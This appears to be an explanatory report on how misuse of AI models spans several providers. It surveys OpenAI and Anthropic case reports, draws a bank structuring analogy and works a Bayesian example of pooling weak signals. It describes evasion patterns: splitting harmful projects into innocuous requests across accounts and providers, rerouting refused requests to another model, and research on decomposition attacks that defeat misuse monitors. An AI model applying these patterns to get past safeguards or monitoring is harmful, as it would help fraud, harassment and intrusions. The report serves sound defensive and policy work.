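# Detecting AI misuse that spans several providers, and sharing intelligence about it

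## What does it mean for AI misuse to be spread across several providers?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the public use their artificial intelligence (AI) models over the internet. Most people use them for ordinary work, but some use them for fraud, hacking or influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. The companies forbid these uses, search for them and ban the accounts they catch, and several now publish reports on what they find.

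However, a ban covers only one company's service, and a wrongdoer can use several. A fraudster might write love letters with one company's model, make a portrait of the supposed sender with another's and translate the victim's replies with a third. Each company would see only a small, unremarkable part of the scheme. Cross-provider misuse is a harmful project that one actor carries out with models from two or more providers. A provider is a company whose service gives people access to a model, usually but not always one it built. The actor (security investigators say "threat actor") is the person or group behind the project, as distinct from the accounts they use, because one actor may hold dozens of accounts.

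OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was "increasingly" disrupting actors who appeared to use several AI models, but gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the company chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse. The published cases therefore show that cross-provider misuse happens and give some idea of its forms, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

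### Routes to a model

What a provider can know about a user depends first on how the user reaches the model.

The most familiar route is a chat account, such as one for OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Opening one requires an email address and sometimes a phone number or a payment card. The provider can then record the time and network address of each visit, along with whatever the person types or uploads. These details help investigators. OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Users also reveal who they are in their chats. Anthropic reported that Iranian propagandists reached Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in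 their chats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam worker in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

Businesses and programmers mostly use an application programming interface (API) instead. Their own software sends text to the model and receives its answers, and each request carries a key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The provider can record the requests and knows whose key it is, but it may know nothing about the customer's users. In April 2026 a China-based studio was using Claude in this way to run fake dating profiles, and at least 25,000 people talked to them within two weeks. The studio's standing instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. Stolen keys make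 misuse even harder to trace, because the records then point to the company that lost the key.

Some people reach a model through an intermediary, such as a large cloud company that sells access to models other firms built. The cloud company may then hold the customer's name and billing details, while the developer holds much less. Some contracts also provide for "zero data retention", which means nobody stores the prompts and answers once the service has processed them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it leaves investigators little to read afterwards. Anthropic describes a platform for life-science researchers, in regions Anthropic does not serve, whose operators used a zero-retention service to hide the content of requests.

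There is also a grey market of unauthorised resellers, who open accounts in bulk, often with false identities or stolen cards, and pass on requests from their own customers. Customers who share an account first appear in the provider's records as one person. Anthropic found a relay behind one account with a randomly generated email address. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

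Finally, some developers publish a model's files for anyone to download. A person who runs such an open-weight model on private hardware has no provider at all, which means that there is no account to ban and no log for anyone to search. (If the person rents the same model from a hosting company, that company is the provider and can keep records like any other.)

### How a provider investigates

A case starts with an automated flag or a tip from outsiders. The flags come from classifiers, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of a forbidden use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as its ways of finding concerning activity. A group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to one influence operation, and a tip from OpenAI led it to another, in Kenya.

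Investigators then try to work out what the user was doing, which is hard because honest people also often ask for help translating text, modifying code and building websites. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behaviour over time because isolated requests reveal so little. Some actors exploit this by splitting a project into harmless-looking pieces. When an Iranian malware developer made about ten openly malicious requests to Claude, the model refused nine in ten of them, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did less well when the same user spread the work over many small sessions. All of those sessions took place on Anthropic's own service. If the developer had spread them over several companies, no investigator would have had the full set.

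Investigators next look for the actor's other accounts using indicators, which are concrete traces they can match, such as an email address, a network address, a web domain or a payment detail. Shared hosting let Anthropic connect about 70 fake news sites, which looked independent of one another, to a single Claude account. Anthropic also worked out that one person in Bangladesh was rotating through 29 accounts. Other clues are less conclusive. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) relies on the language of the prompts, the use of VPNs, and matches between text from ChatGPT and posts on X. It also notes that an account in this campaign had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but does not conclude from this that the two were connected. Such caution matters because a wrong link can lead to an innocent person losing their account.

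Once investigators are confident, the provider bans the accounts, adjusts its detection tools and may share what it has learned with other companies, the authorities or the public. Such information about actors, their methods and the traces they leave is called threat intelligence. Bans do not always last. After Anthropic banned the operators of the platform for life-science researchers in May 2026, they returned within days, and within weeks they were using subscriptions under new identities.

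Even a well-run investigation covers only what happens on the provider's own service. OpenAI says it cannot independently verify anything the actor in one malware case did elsewhere, and Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live. Providers see even less when an actor uses several models. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, says in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* that investigators then get "just a glimpse" of how the actor uses any one model.

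### How several providers come into one project

In the simplest pattern, an operation uses different models for different tasks. Models vary in price and strengths, and someone setting up a fraud will choose among them much as a legitimate business would. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for the profile pictures. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh had Claude write image prompts, which probably went to another company's model, since Claude does not make images. In the cases that OpenAI described in October 2025, according to Axios, the actors typically planned in ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. This pattern is the hardest to investigate because a provider may see only its own part of the operation, such as the profile pictures.

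Other actors give several models the same task, either to compare the answers or to have a backup. For example, a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties used software that vetted findings from different AI models. Each provider may see most of such a project, so any one of them could in principle recognise it alone. But a ban by one provider doesn't stop the actor from continuing the work with another.

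A project can also change providers partway, after a model refuses to help or a provider bans the user. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* adds that the group likely used a different model to prepare the campaign. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published the other model's records. The evidence is firmer for the life-science platform, whose developers built in a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The provider that refused often has the best evidence of what the user wanted, but the next provider to get the request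 doesn't know about the refusal.

It is harder to tell whether a ban drove an actor to another provider. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI then recognised the actor as one whose accounts it had disrupted the year before. The actor may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, or it may have been using both companies' models all along and been noticed by each at different times.

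Resellers can spread a user's requests across several providers without the user knowing. A relay may have accounts with several developers and choose one for each request. Some relays also deceive their customers. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold discounted Claude access but returned answers from a different model, and its software stole customers' passwords. A provider that finds a relay in its traffic therefore has to work out which requests came from which person, and it may see only some of each person's requests.

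Some actors use an open-weight model privately alongside a commercial one. A consultant building a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service did the engineering with Claude, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work on Claude but left the system running. This is not strictly cross-provider misuse if only one provider is involved. An investigator still sees a project with missing pieces, but no other company holds them, so exchanging records could not supply them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If so, careless actors are overrepresented in the published cases.

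### Cash deposits at three banks

Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades. US financial institutions must file a report with the government on cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation since, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Suppose someone wants to deposit $27,000 in cash without the government hearing of it. Depositing $9,000 at each of three branches of the same bank on the same day should not work. The federal rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one bank. It requires the bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank would then report the $27,000 to the government.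 If the same person deposits $9,000 at each of three different banks, each bank receives a deposit below the threshold and none of them has to file this report. Splitting money this way, often with several people carrying the cash, is called smurfing.

Splitting the $27,000 into three deposits is illegal even though each deposit went to a different bank. *31 CFR 1010.100(xx)* defines this practice, called structuring, to include transactions "at one or more financial institutions", whether or not the sum passes $10,000 at any single one. However, each bank holds only a third of the evidence. A clerk may still find a $9,000 deposit odd, and banks file separate reports on suspected crime, but this requires something about the deposit to look wrong by itself.

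A bank can add up the deposits it receives because it holds the records and knows, within limits, who its customers are. When it files a report, it must record the specific details it used to verify the customer's identity, such as a driver's licence number. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, says that writing "known customer" is not enough. But the bank cannot see other banks' records. Its duty to add up deposits extends only as far as its knowledge, a limit that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stresses in its guidance on businesses with a common owner.

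The figures in the example may become outdated. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that members of Congress want a higher threshold. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise it to $30,000, and the $27,000 could then go into a single bank without this report. The problem would have the same structure with larger sums.

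An AI provider that ties 29 accounts to one person is doing roughly what a bank does when it links a customer's transactions across its branches, and it too can't see the accounts that person holds elsewhere. The provider is worse off than the bank because its customers may have given it only a made-up email address, and because it has no amounts to add up. A bank can add three transactions of $9,000 to get $27,000, but a provider has to judge whether a portrait, a translation and a batch of friendly messages amount to a fraud. Since 2001, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has at least given US banks legal cover for comparing suspicions with one another. For AI providers, as for banks, detecting activity spread across several of them depends on what each can see and what it may tell the others.

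## What do published reports show about operations that used several AI models?

Published cases rarely include records from two companies, which would be the best proof that one actor used both companies' models. Usually, OpenAI was investigating ChatGPT accounts and noticed that a user had mentioned another company's model, written instructions for one, or provided a picture that one had apparently made. Since February 2025, OpenAI has described at least eight cases with some evidence of a second AI tool. That evidence ranges in quality from a separate investigation by another provider to a question about how to install a program.

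### An actor that two providers found

OpenAI and Anthropic each disrupted an influence operation by the same actor. OpenAI had named its 2024 case "A2Z", and in October 2025 it said that a report Anthropic published that March had enabled it to connect the two operations.

This is better evidence than a user's remark about another tool, because each company had records of what the actor did on its own service. However, the link between the two operations rests on OpenAI's judgement, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not say which traces matched. OpenAI also gave no figures in October for the operation's reach.

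### Pictures and videos from another model

In the same month, OpenAI described the return of "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that it had first disrupted a year earlier and that looks like the work of a marketing company. The operators pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a video script, then for a French translation, a description and hashtags. For more elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for a video model. OpenAI found a TikTok video praising Russia's forces in Africa whose scenes matched these prompts. One of its captions had a French spelling mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, probably because someone had transcribed the caption from the audio without asking a French speaker to check it.

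OpenAI therefore had the script and the prompts, and anyone could watch the finished video. It couldn't tell which service had made the footage, and it cites no confirmation from another provider. It also couldn't identify the service behind an artificial newsreader who presented many of the operation's clips. It is still fairly safe to conclude that the operators used some other video tool, because the videos exist and do not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

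The videos seem to have attracted little interest. The newsreader's TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers, and its 56 videos averaged 105 likes each, with views ranging from 87 to 63,300. A YouTube channel with the same newsreader collected about 255,000 views over 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to how far their material spreads beyond their own accounts. It put Stop News in Category 2, for activity on several platforms with little real uptake. It had originally chosen Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to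 the sites.

A second Russian case includes a rare example of another model's apparent output. Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI banned an account used to write articles and social media posts about African politics. It named the operation "No Bell" after an article recommending Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini model, and once asked it to modify a picture that appeared to have come from Gemini. The picture then became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. OpenAI does not explain how it recognised the picture as Gemini's, and it cites no confirmation from Google. But the user had named Gemini in the prompts, so the identification does not depend on the picture alone.

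The No Bell operation was more successful than Stop News. Its Facebook pages were small (the largest that OpenAI mentions had some 3,000 followers before Meta removed it), but African news websites published its long articles. Many carried the byline of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles and no credible evidence that he existed. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 4, which covers operations that reach mainstream media. Little of this success can be attributed to Gemini, whose known contribution was the banner of a Facebook page. The news sites published text articles, and generating such articles was one of the user's main uses of ChatGPT.

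### Code, plans and questions

In other cases OpenAI saw only preparations. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a surveillance tool. According to the pitches, the tool searched social media for posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests, so that its owners could inform the Chinese authorities. One account supplied code that appeared to be for this tool and asked ChatGPT to debug it. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and Ollama, a program for running downloaded models.

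The same account worked on separate code, apparently for analysing malware, and referred to Alibaba's Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model. Axios mentions DeepSeek and Llama together in its report on the case, but OpenAI connects only Llama with the surveillance code.

A model's name in code is good evidence that the programmer intended to use that model, but OpenAI could not know whether, how or where anyone had run this code. Meta probably had no log of it either, since Llama can run privately. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI was careful to tell Axios that the actor "at least mentions" several models. The operation's effect is also uncertain. The users asked ChatGPT to proofread pitches for the tool, which claimed that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify the claims.

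In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that shared infrastructure with Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two groups that public reporting attributes to China. Some of these users wanted help running other companies' models, such as DeepSeek's, locally. One researched how ChatGPT and DeepSeek could automate penetration testing, which means probing a network for weaknesses, as both intruders and authorized security firms do. OpenAI did not report a working system that combined the two models, and it named no victims. It found no evidence that its models had given the groups abilities they could not have got from public sources.

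The phishing group in OpenAI's October 2025 report left similar evidence. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and had it draft phishing emails in several languages and help with their software. They also researched how DeepSeek might automate more of the work, such as picking targets from web pages and writing content that would interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if they did, which model they used.

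Outside evidence supports the claim that this group sent phishing emails. The security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported on activity that overlapped with the ChatGPT accounts, and the shared email address mentioned earlier is another link. OpenAI offers no comparable evidence about DeepSeek. OpenAI thinks the group gained mainly speed and better language, but it does not say how many recipients the emails deceived.

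The second AI tool in an operation can be something other than a chatbot, such as face-swapping software. In February 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably in China, that were used to draft emails from a supposed consulting firm called Nimbus Hub. The emails offered American state officials and policy analysts paid consultations and tried to move them quickly to a video call. One user asked how to install FaceFusion, which swaps faces in images and video, and uploaded a screenshot of their computer's specifications. The user said they wanted to use the software live, presumably to disguise their face on video calls. OpenAI could not determine whether the user's colleagues had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

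The fake-dating studio and the French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's cases above both actually used several models. These cases matter because OpenAI provides little evidence of fraud or hacking with several models. Its hacking cases consist of research and questions, and none of the scams in its October 2025 report involved an identified second model.

### An official's status reports

OpenAI's best-known case is based on a single ChatGPT account, whose user it links to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on what they called "cyber special operations", a programme of covert influence and harassment aimed at critics of the Chinese government. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are language models, the third recognises objects in images, and all three can run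 on private computers. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. People also have reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors, particularly about their use of fashionable technology.

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, is weaker evidence of a second model than it first appears. The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, so CyberScoop inferred that another model had probably helped. But the user's original request, in mid-October 2025, already outlined six elements, including complaints about the cost of living and accusations of far-right leanings. The progress report that the user brought in at the end of the month largely followed that outline, omitting only the part about conditions in Inner Mongolia. Officials with an outline and plenty of staff could have carried it out without asking any model for a plan.

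Some cartoons provide a better clue that the operators used another developer's model. The progress report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found the hashtag on several websites from late October. An account on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, used it in posts mocking Takaichi. The site listed four of the account's five cartoons as AI-generated, and they do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models. The rare hashtag and the timing suggest that the account belonged to the operation. If it did, the operators used somebody else's image model, though nobody has established whose.

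The Takaichi campaign seems to have reached almost no one. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108. The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The wider programme was much larger and possibly more harmful. The user claimed that 300 people worked on it in one province. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, though fewer than 150 drew more than 300 shares or comments. The user also claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. OpenAI could check only part of this. For example, it confirmed that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, but not that the operation's false complaints had caused the restriction.

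### Signs that are easy to misread

A provider often finds material in an operation that its own model didn't produce. That material may have come from another AI model or from some other source.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert body called the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT wrote many of the social media posts but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI examined 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Other text on the site seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. One article calls Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. An ordinary translation program could have produced this text, so the case is not evidence of multi-model use.

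It is less clear whether an Iranian operation used several models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that one user had generated articles with ChatGPT, and that the versions on the operation's websites were worded differently. OpenAI used its own models to compare the texts and concluded that the published versions were very likely rewrites. The user may have rewritten the articles with another model, with a paraphrasing tool, or by hand.

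An operation can also use several AI tools from one company. The Cambodian scammers in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case combined ordinary ChatGPT accounts with an automated receptionist for a fake dating agency, and may have defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The receptionist used OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could see both uses. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, involves two models in a different sense. Google treats it as misuse when people do it to Gemini without permission.

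### How common is it?

The cases show that some actors use, or plan to use, several models, but not how many actors do so, because OpenAI learned about the other models from users' requests. It learned about Gemini when a user asked for Gemini prompts, and about the local models when an official wanted a report polished. A scammer who writes messages with ChatGPT and makes portraits elsewhere has no reason to mention the portraits. OpenAI would then record the case as ordinary misuse of ChatGPT, and later counts would include it among the single-model cases.

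Other biases make the share of operations that used several models look larger. Companies choose which cases to publish, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own reports, and a hacker who combines an American and a Chinese model makes a more interesting report than one who repeatedly asks a single model for the same translation. Some of OpenAI's examples may also not involve a second model, since a user can ask about DeepSeek without using it. We can't assume that the opposing biases cancel out, so the published cases don't support an estimate of the true share.

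Only a minority of the OpenAI cases counted here contain evidence of an identifiable second model. The June 2025 report has one such case out of ten, and the October 2025 report has two out of seven, with A2Z mentioned separately in the summary. The February 2026 report also has two out of seven, or three if FaceFusion is included. None of the three operations that OpenAI described in June and August 2026 has any such evidence. These figures are weak evidence of whether the use of multiple models is "increasing", as OpenAI said, because the samples are tiny and the company selected them.

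Scripps News reported in October 2025 that "many" of the networks OpenAI had disrupted were using ChatGPT alongside models such as Claude or DeepSeek, including for scam messages. OpenAI's case studies do not support this. They describe the phishing group researching DeepSeek, and Claude appears only through the A2Z connection, which concerned an influence operation. OpenAI may well know of more cases than it has published, but readers can't assess those.

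### Why use more than one model?

Using several AI models doesn't necessarily mean that someone is trying to avoid detection, though that is the most worrying explanation. Most people who use several models have no such aim, and may have run out of free messages on one of them. OpenAI says that threat actors typically use AI alongside more traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. A second model may simply be one more tool.

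The Stop News operators turned to another company partly because they wanted footage and had been using ChatGPT for text. That doesn't fully explain the choice, because OpenAI has its own video model, Sora, and a user in a different Russian operation made promotional clips with it. Perhaps the Stop News operators found another service cheaper or better, or were already used to it. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which of these explanations is right.

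It is less clear why users in China choose ChatGPT. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so they need a VPN to use it, while DeepSeek and Qwen are readily available. In June 2026, after finding that Chinese operators had used its models to attack the American AI industry, OpenAI noted the irony and said it could not determine why they had done so. One plausible reason is personal habit. In October 2025 OpenAI judged that the government-linked Chinese users it had banned were acting as individuals, not as part of an official adoption of ChatGPT. An official might like using ChatGPT to polish reports even if their department uses Chinese models.

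Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI keys during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Attackers who rely on stolen keys will presumably use whichever models those keys give access to.

Users also switch models because of refusals. The clearest example is the life-science platform's built-in rerouting, which gets around a safeguard but doesn't necessarily hide the user from either company.

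Some actors do try to hide. One malware developer opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, used temporary email addresses, and asked for a single improvement to the code each time. All the accounts were with OpenAI, which still found them. The No Bell user and several groups of scammers had ChatGPT leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. This was probably meant to fool the audience more than the provider.

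By contrast, the operators who used or considered several models were often open about it. The No Bell user named Gemini in prompts to ChatGPT, and the Chinese official pasted in reports that listed the department's other models. People who had divided their work to stop any one company from seeing all of it would be unlikely to reveal this, so evasion is a poor explanation for most of the known cases. It could explain undetected cases much better, because an actor who splits a project carefully would also avoid mentioning the other models.

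A person's reason for using several models affects what companies could find by comparing records. Someone who uses three models for convenience may well register for all of them with the same email address or card, but someone trying to avoid detection will probably use different details for each, and a simple search for shared details would miss them.

### The cases compared

The table covers the eight OpenAI cases. "None cited" means that OpenAI's report mentions no confirmation from the other model's provider.

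| Case and date of report | What OpenAI saw directly | How it learned of the other tool | Confirmation | Known effect | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2Z (October 2025) | The actor's earlier use of ChatGPT | Anthropic's public report | Anthropic published its own investigation; OpenAI made the link | Not given in the October report | Which traces matched; whether the actor switched or used both throughout |
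| Stop News (October 2025) | Scripts, translations and video prompts | The prompts, and matching videos online | None cited | Small audiences; Category 2 | Which service made the videos |
| No Bell (February 2026) | Articles, Gemini prompts and an apparent Gemini image | The user named Gemini and supplied the image | None cited | Articles on African news sites; low Category 4 | How much else the user made with Gemini |
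| Peer Review (February 2025) | Sales pitches and code | Code naming Llama; references to Qwen and DeepSeek | None cited; a private copy of Llama would leave Meta no log | Unverified claims of reports to Chinese authorities | Whether anyone ran the tool |
| Keyhole and Vixen Panda (June 2025) | Technical questions and research | Questions about DeepSeek | None cited | No victims named | Whether the users combined the models |
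| Phishing group (October 2025) | Draft emails and work on software | Research into automation with DeepSeek | None cited | Faster work and better language | Whether they built the automation, and with which model |
| Nimbus Hub (February 2026) | Draft emails and a request for installation help | The user asked about FaceFusion | None cited | No evidence of replies | Whether anyone sent the emails or used the software |
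| Chinese law enforcement (February 2026) | One user's plans and status reports | The reports named DeepSeek, Qwen and YOLO | None cited | Takaichi campaign barely seen; some claims of harm to dissidents | Which models the teams really used, and for what |

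## How much can one provider detect alone, and what would pooled records add?

Detecting misuse that spans several providers involves three tasks: judging whether a single request is harmful, recognising when many harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful project, and linking the accounts that one actor holds at different providers. These tasks are worth assessing separately, because a company could be excellent at judging requests and still have no way to link its users to another company's.

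The fraudster described earlier needs love letters, a portrait and translated replies. If they ask a model to help trick a widow out of her savings, that request alone reveals the fraud. If they ask one company for the letters, portrait and translations without stating the purpose, the company may still recognise the fraud by looking at the whole account. If they split the requests among three companies, no company can see all of them until somebody links the accounts.

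A provider working alone can judge the requests on its own service. It can also recognise a project if enough of the project passes through accounts it can connect. It usually can't link its accounts to those at other providers, because it doesn't have the other providers' records. It can do so only by luck, such as when a user mentions the other model, or when the other provider publishes what it found, as Anthropic did in the A2Z case.

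### What one provider can do

Even on a single service, a harmful project spread over several requests is harder to detect than a single harmful request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference using questions about biology and computer security that safety-trained models refuse to answer. The researchers tested how well Llama Guard, Meta's program for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, detected jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering outright, and sets of smaller, innocent-looking questions used to get at the same answers. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on the jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the smaller questions. After the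 researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

The researchers then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts, kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and had a model judge these together. This raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history seems to help mainly when the model can reason well about it. Detection got worse when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history. The test also assumed that the provider could link all of a user's prompts, which it often can't do when an actor uses many accounts.

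Newer monitors do better when all the requests are in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In 582 scenarios, the user split a harmful goal into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these conversations from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95.

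However, the monitors timed their alarms poorly. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The researchers gave credit only for a first alarm between messages 25 and 68, because an earlier one would interrupt work that was not yet harmful and a later one would come after the passwords had been sent. All the monitors did badly by this measure when the user had split up the goal. If the user in that transcript had switched to another company's agent after message 20, the first company would have seen a suspicious draft but nothing that the benchmark counts as harmful.

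These conversations were also artificial. One model wrote both the agent's replies and the results of its tools. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, because real attackers can be more inventive.

An actor may also spread a project over many accounts at one provider, like the person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that standard monitors perform poorly against this. It describes a monitor that compares each new request with related requests from other accounts and then judges the whole group. A provider can do this for its own service because it holds all the requests. But similar requests can come from different people, such as students asking about the same homework on the same evening. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues,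 2026) concludes that monitoring across requests fails when a service can't tell which accounts belong together, though it bases this on constructed data, not real traffic.

Social networks have worked on this problem for longer. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) explains that finding coordinated accounts requires analysing how they interact as well as what they write. For example, a group of accounts may post at the same times in similar machine-written phrases. AI providers have less evidence of interaction, because their users talk to the model and not to one another.

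Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can do harm by combining models that are each safe. Such misuse would remain possible even if every company judged requests perfectly.

### Five weak signals

A made-up example shows how much evidence a provider can lose when an actor splits an operation across several providers. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is malicious, and that a provider acts only when it is at least 90% confident that an account is malicious. The operation leaves five signals, such as a throwaway email address or a batch of near-identical messages to strangers. A malicious account is ten times as likely as an honest one to show each signal. Suppose also that the signals are independent within each group, so a malicious account that shows one signal is no more or less likely to show the others, and the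 same is true of an honest account.

Before anyone has seen a signal, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies these odds by ten, so five signals multiply them by 10⁵, or 100,000. The odds become 100,000 to 9,999, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. A provider that saw all five signals would therefore act.

Now suppose the actor uses three providers. Two see two signals each, and the third sees one. For each of the first two, the odds are 100 to 9,999, or about 1%. For the third, they are 10 to 9,999, or about 0.1%. All three would be right to do nothing, since about 99 in 100 accounts with two such signals are honest.

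| Signals seen | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds | Confidence that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |

To catch this actor, the providers would have to exchange evidence that none of them considers worth acting on. If they shared only the accounts they had banned, this actor's accounts would not be included. Averaging their levels of confidence wouldn't help, because the average of 1%, 1% and 0.1% is still below 1%. They would need to share which signals they had seen, so that someone could multiply the likelihood ratios of all five signals together and count the starting odds only once.

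A good tip can achieve some of the same effect with much less sharing. If an outside researcher gives one of the first two providers a list of ten accounts and good reason to think that one of them is malicious, the odds for each account start at 1 to 9. Two signals then raise them to 100 to 9, a probability of 92%, and the provider could act without seeing anyone else's records. Several published cases began with an outside tip, such as Meta's, which led OpenAI to the No Bell operation.

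Pooled records can also clear honest customers. If a provider acts at 91% confidence, one in eleven of the accounts it acts against is honest. Another provider may know that one of these customers is a security company with years of legitimate use. If such a record is ten times as common among honest accounts as among malicious ones, the odds that the account is malicious fall from 10:1 to 1:1, and the provider would leave it alone.

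### Overlapping signals and uncertain links

Real signals are rarely independent. Someone who uses a VPN, as plenty of honest people do, may appear to be in an unexpected country, to be awake at odd hours for that country, and to share a network address with known abusers. A provider might count these as three signals, even though they all result from the VPN. If three of the five signals are really one, the evidence multiplies the odds by 1,000 instead of 100,000, and confidence falls from 91% to 9%. If the signals only partly overlap, so that the first multiplies the odds by ten but each later one only by five, the total is 6,250 and confidence is 38%.

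Pooling records can make this mistake worse. The same VPN will show up at all three providers, and if they treat it as three pieces of evidence, they will become too confident that an honest user is misusing their systems.

Signals from different providers are sometimes more informative together than separately. One provider may receive a request for a portrait of an invented surgeon, and another a request for a love letter signed with a surgeon's name. Either request may be innocent, but if the name on the letter matches the name attached to the portrait, the combination is far more suspicious than either request alone. A system that only multiplied separate scores would miss this. Detecting it would require comparing what the two accounts had asked for, which means exchanging more sensitive information.

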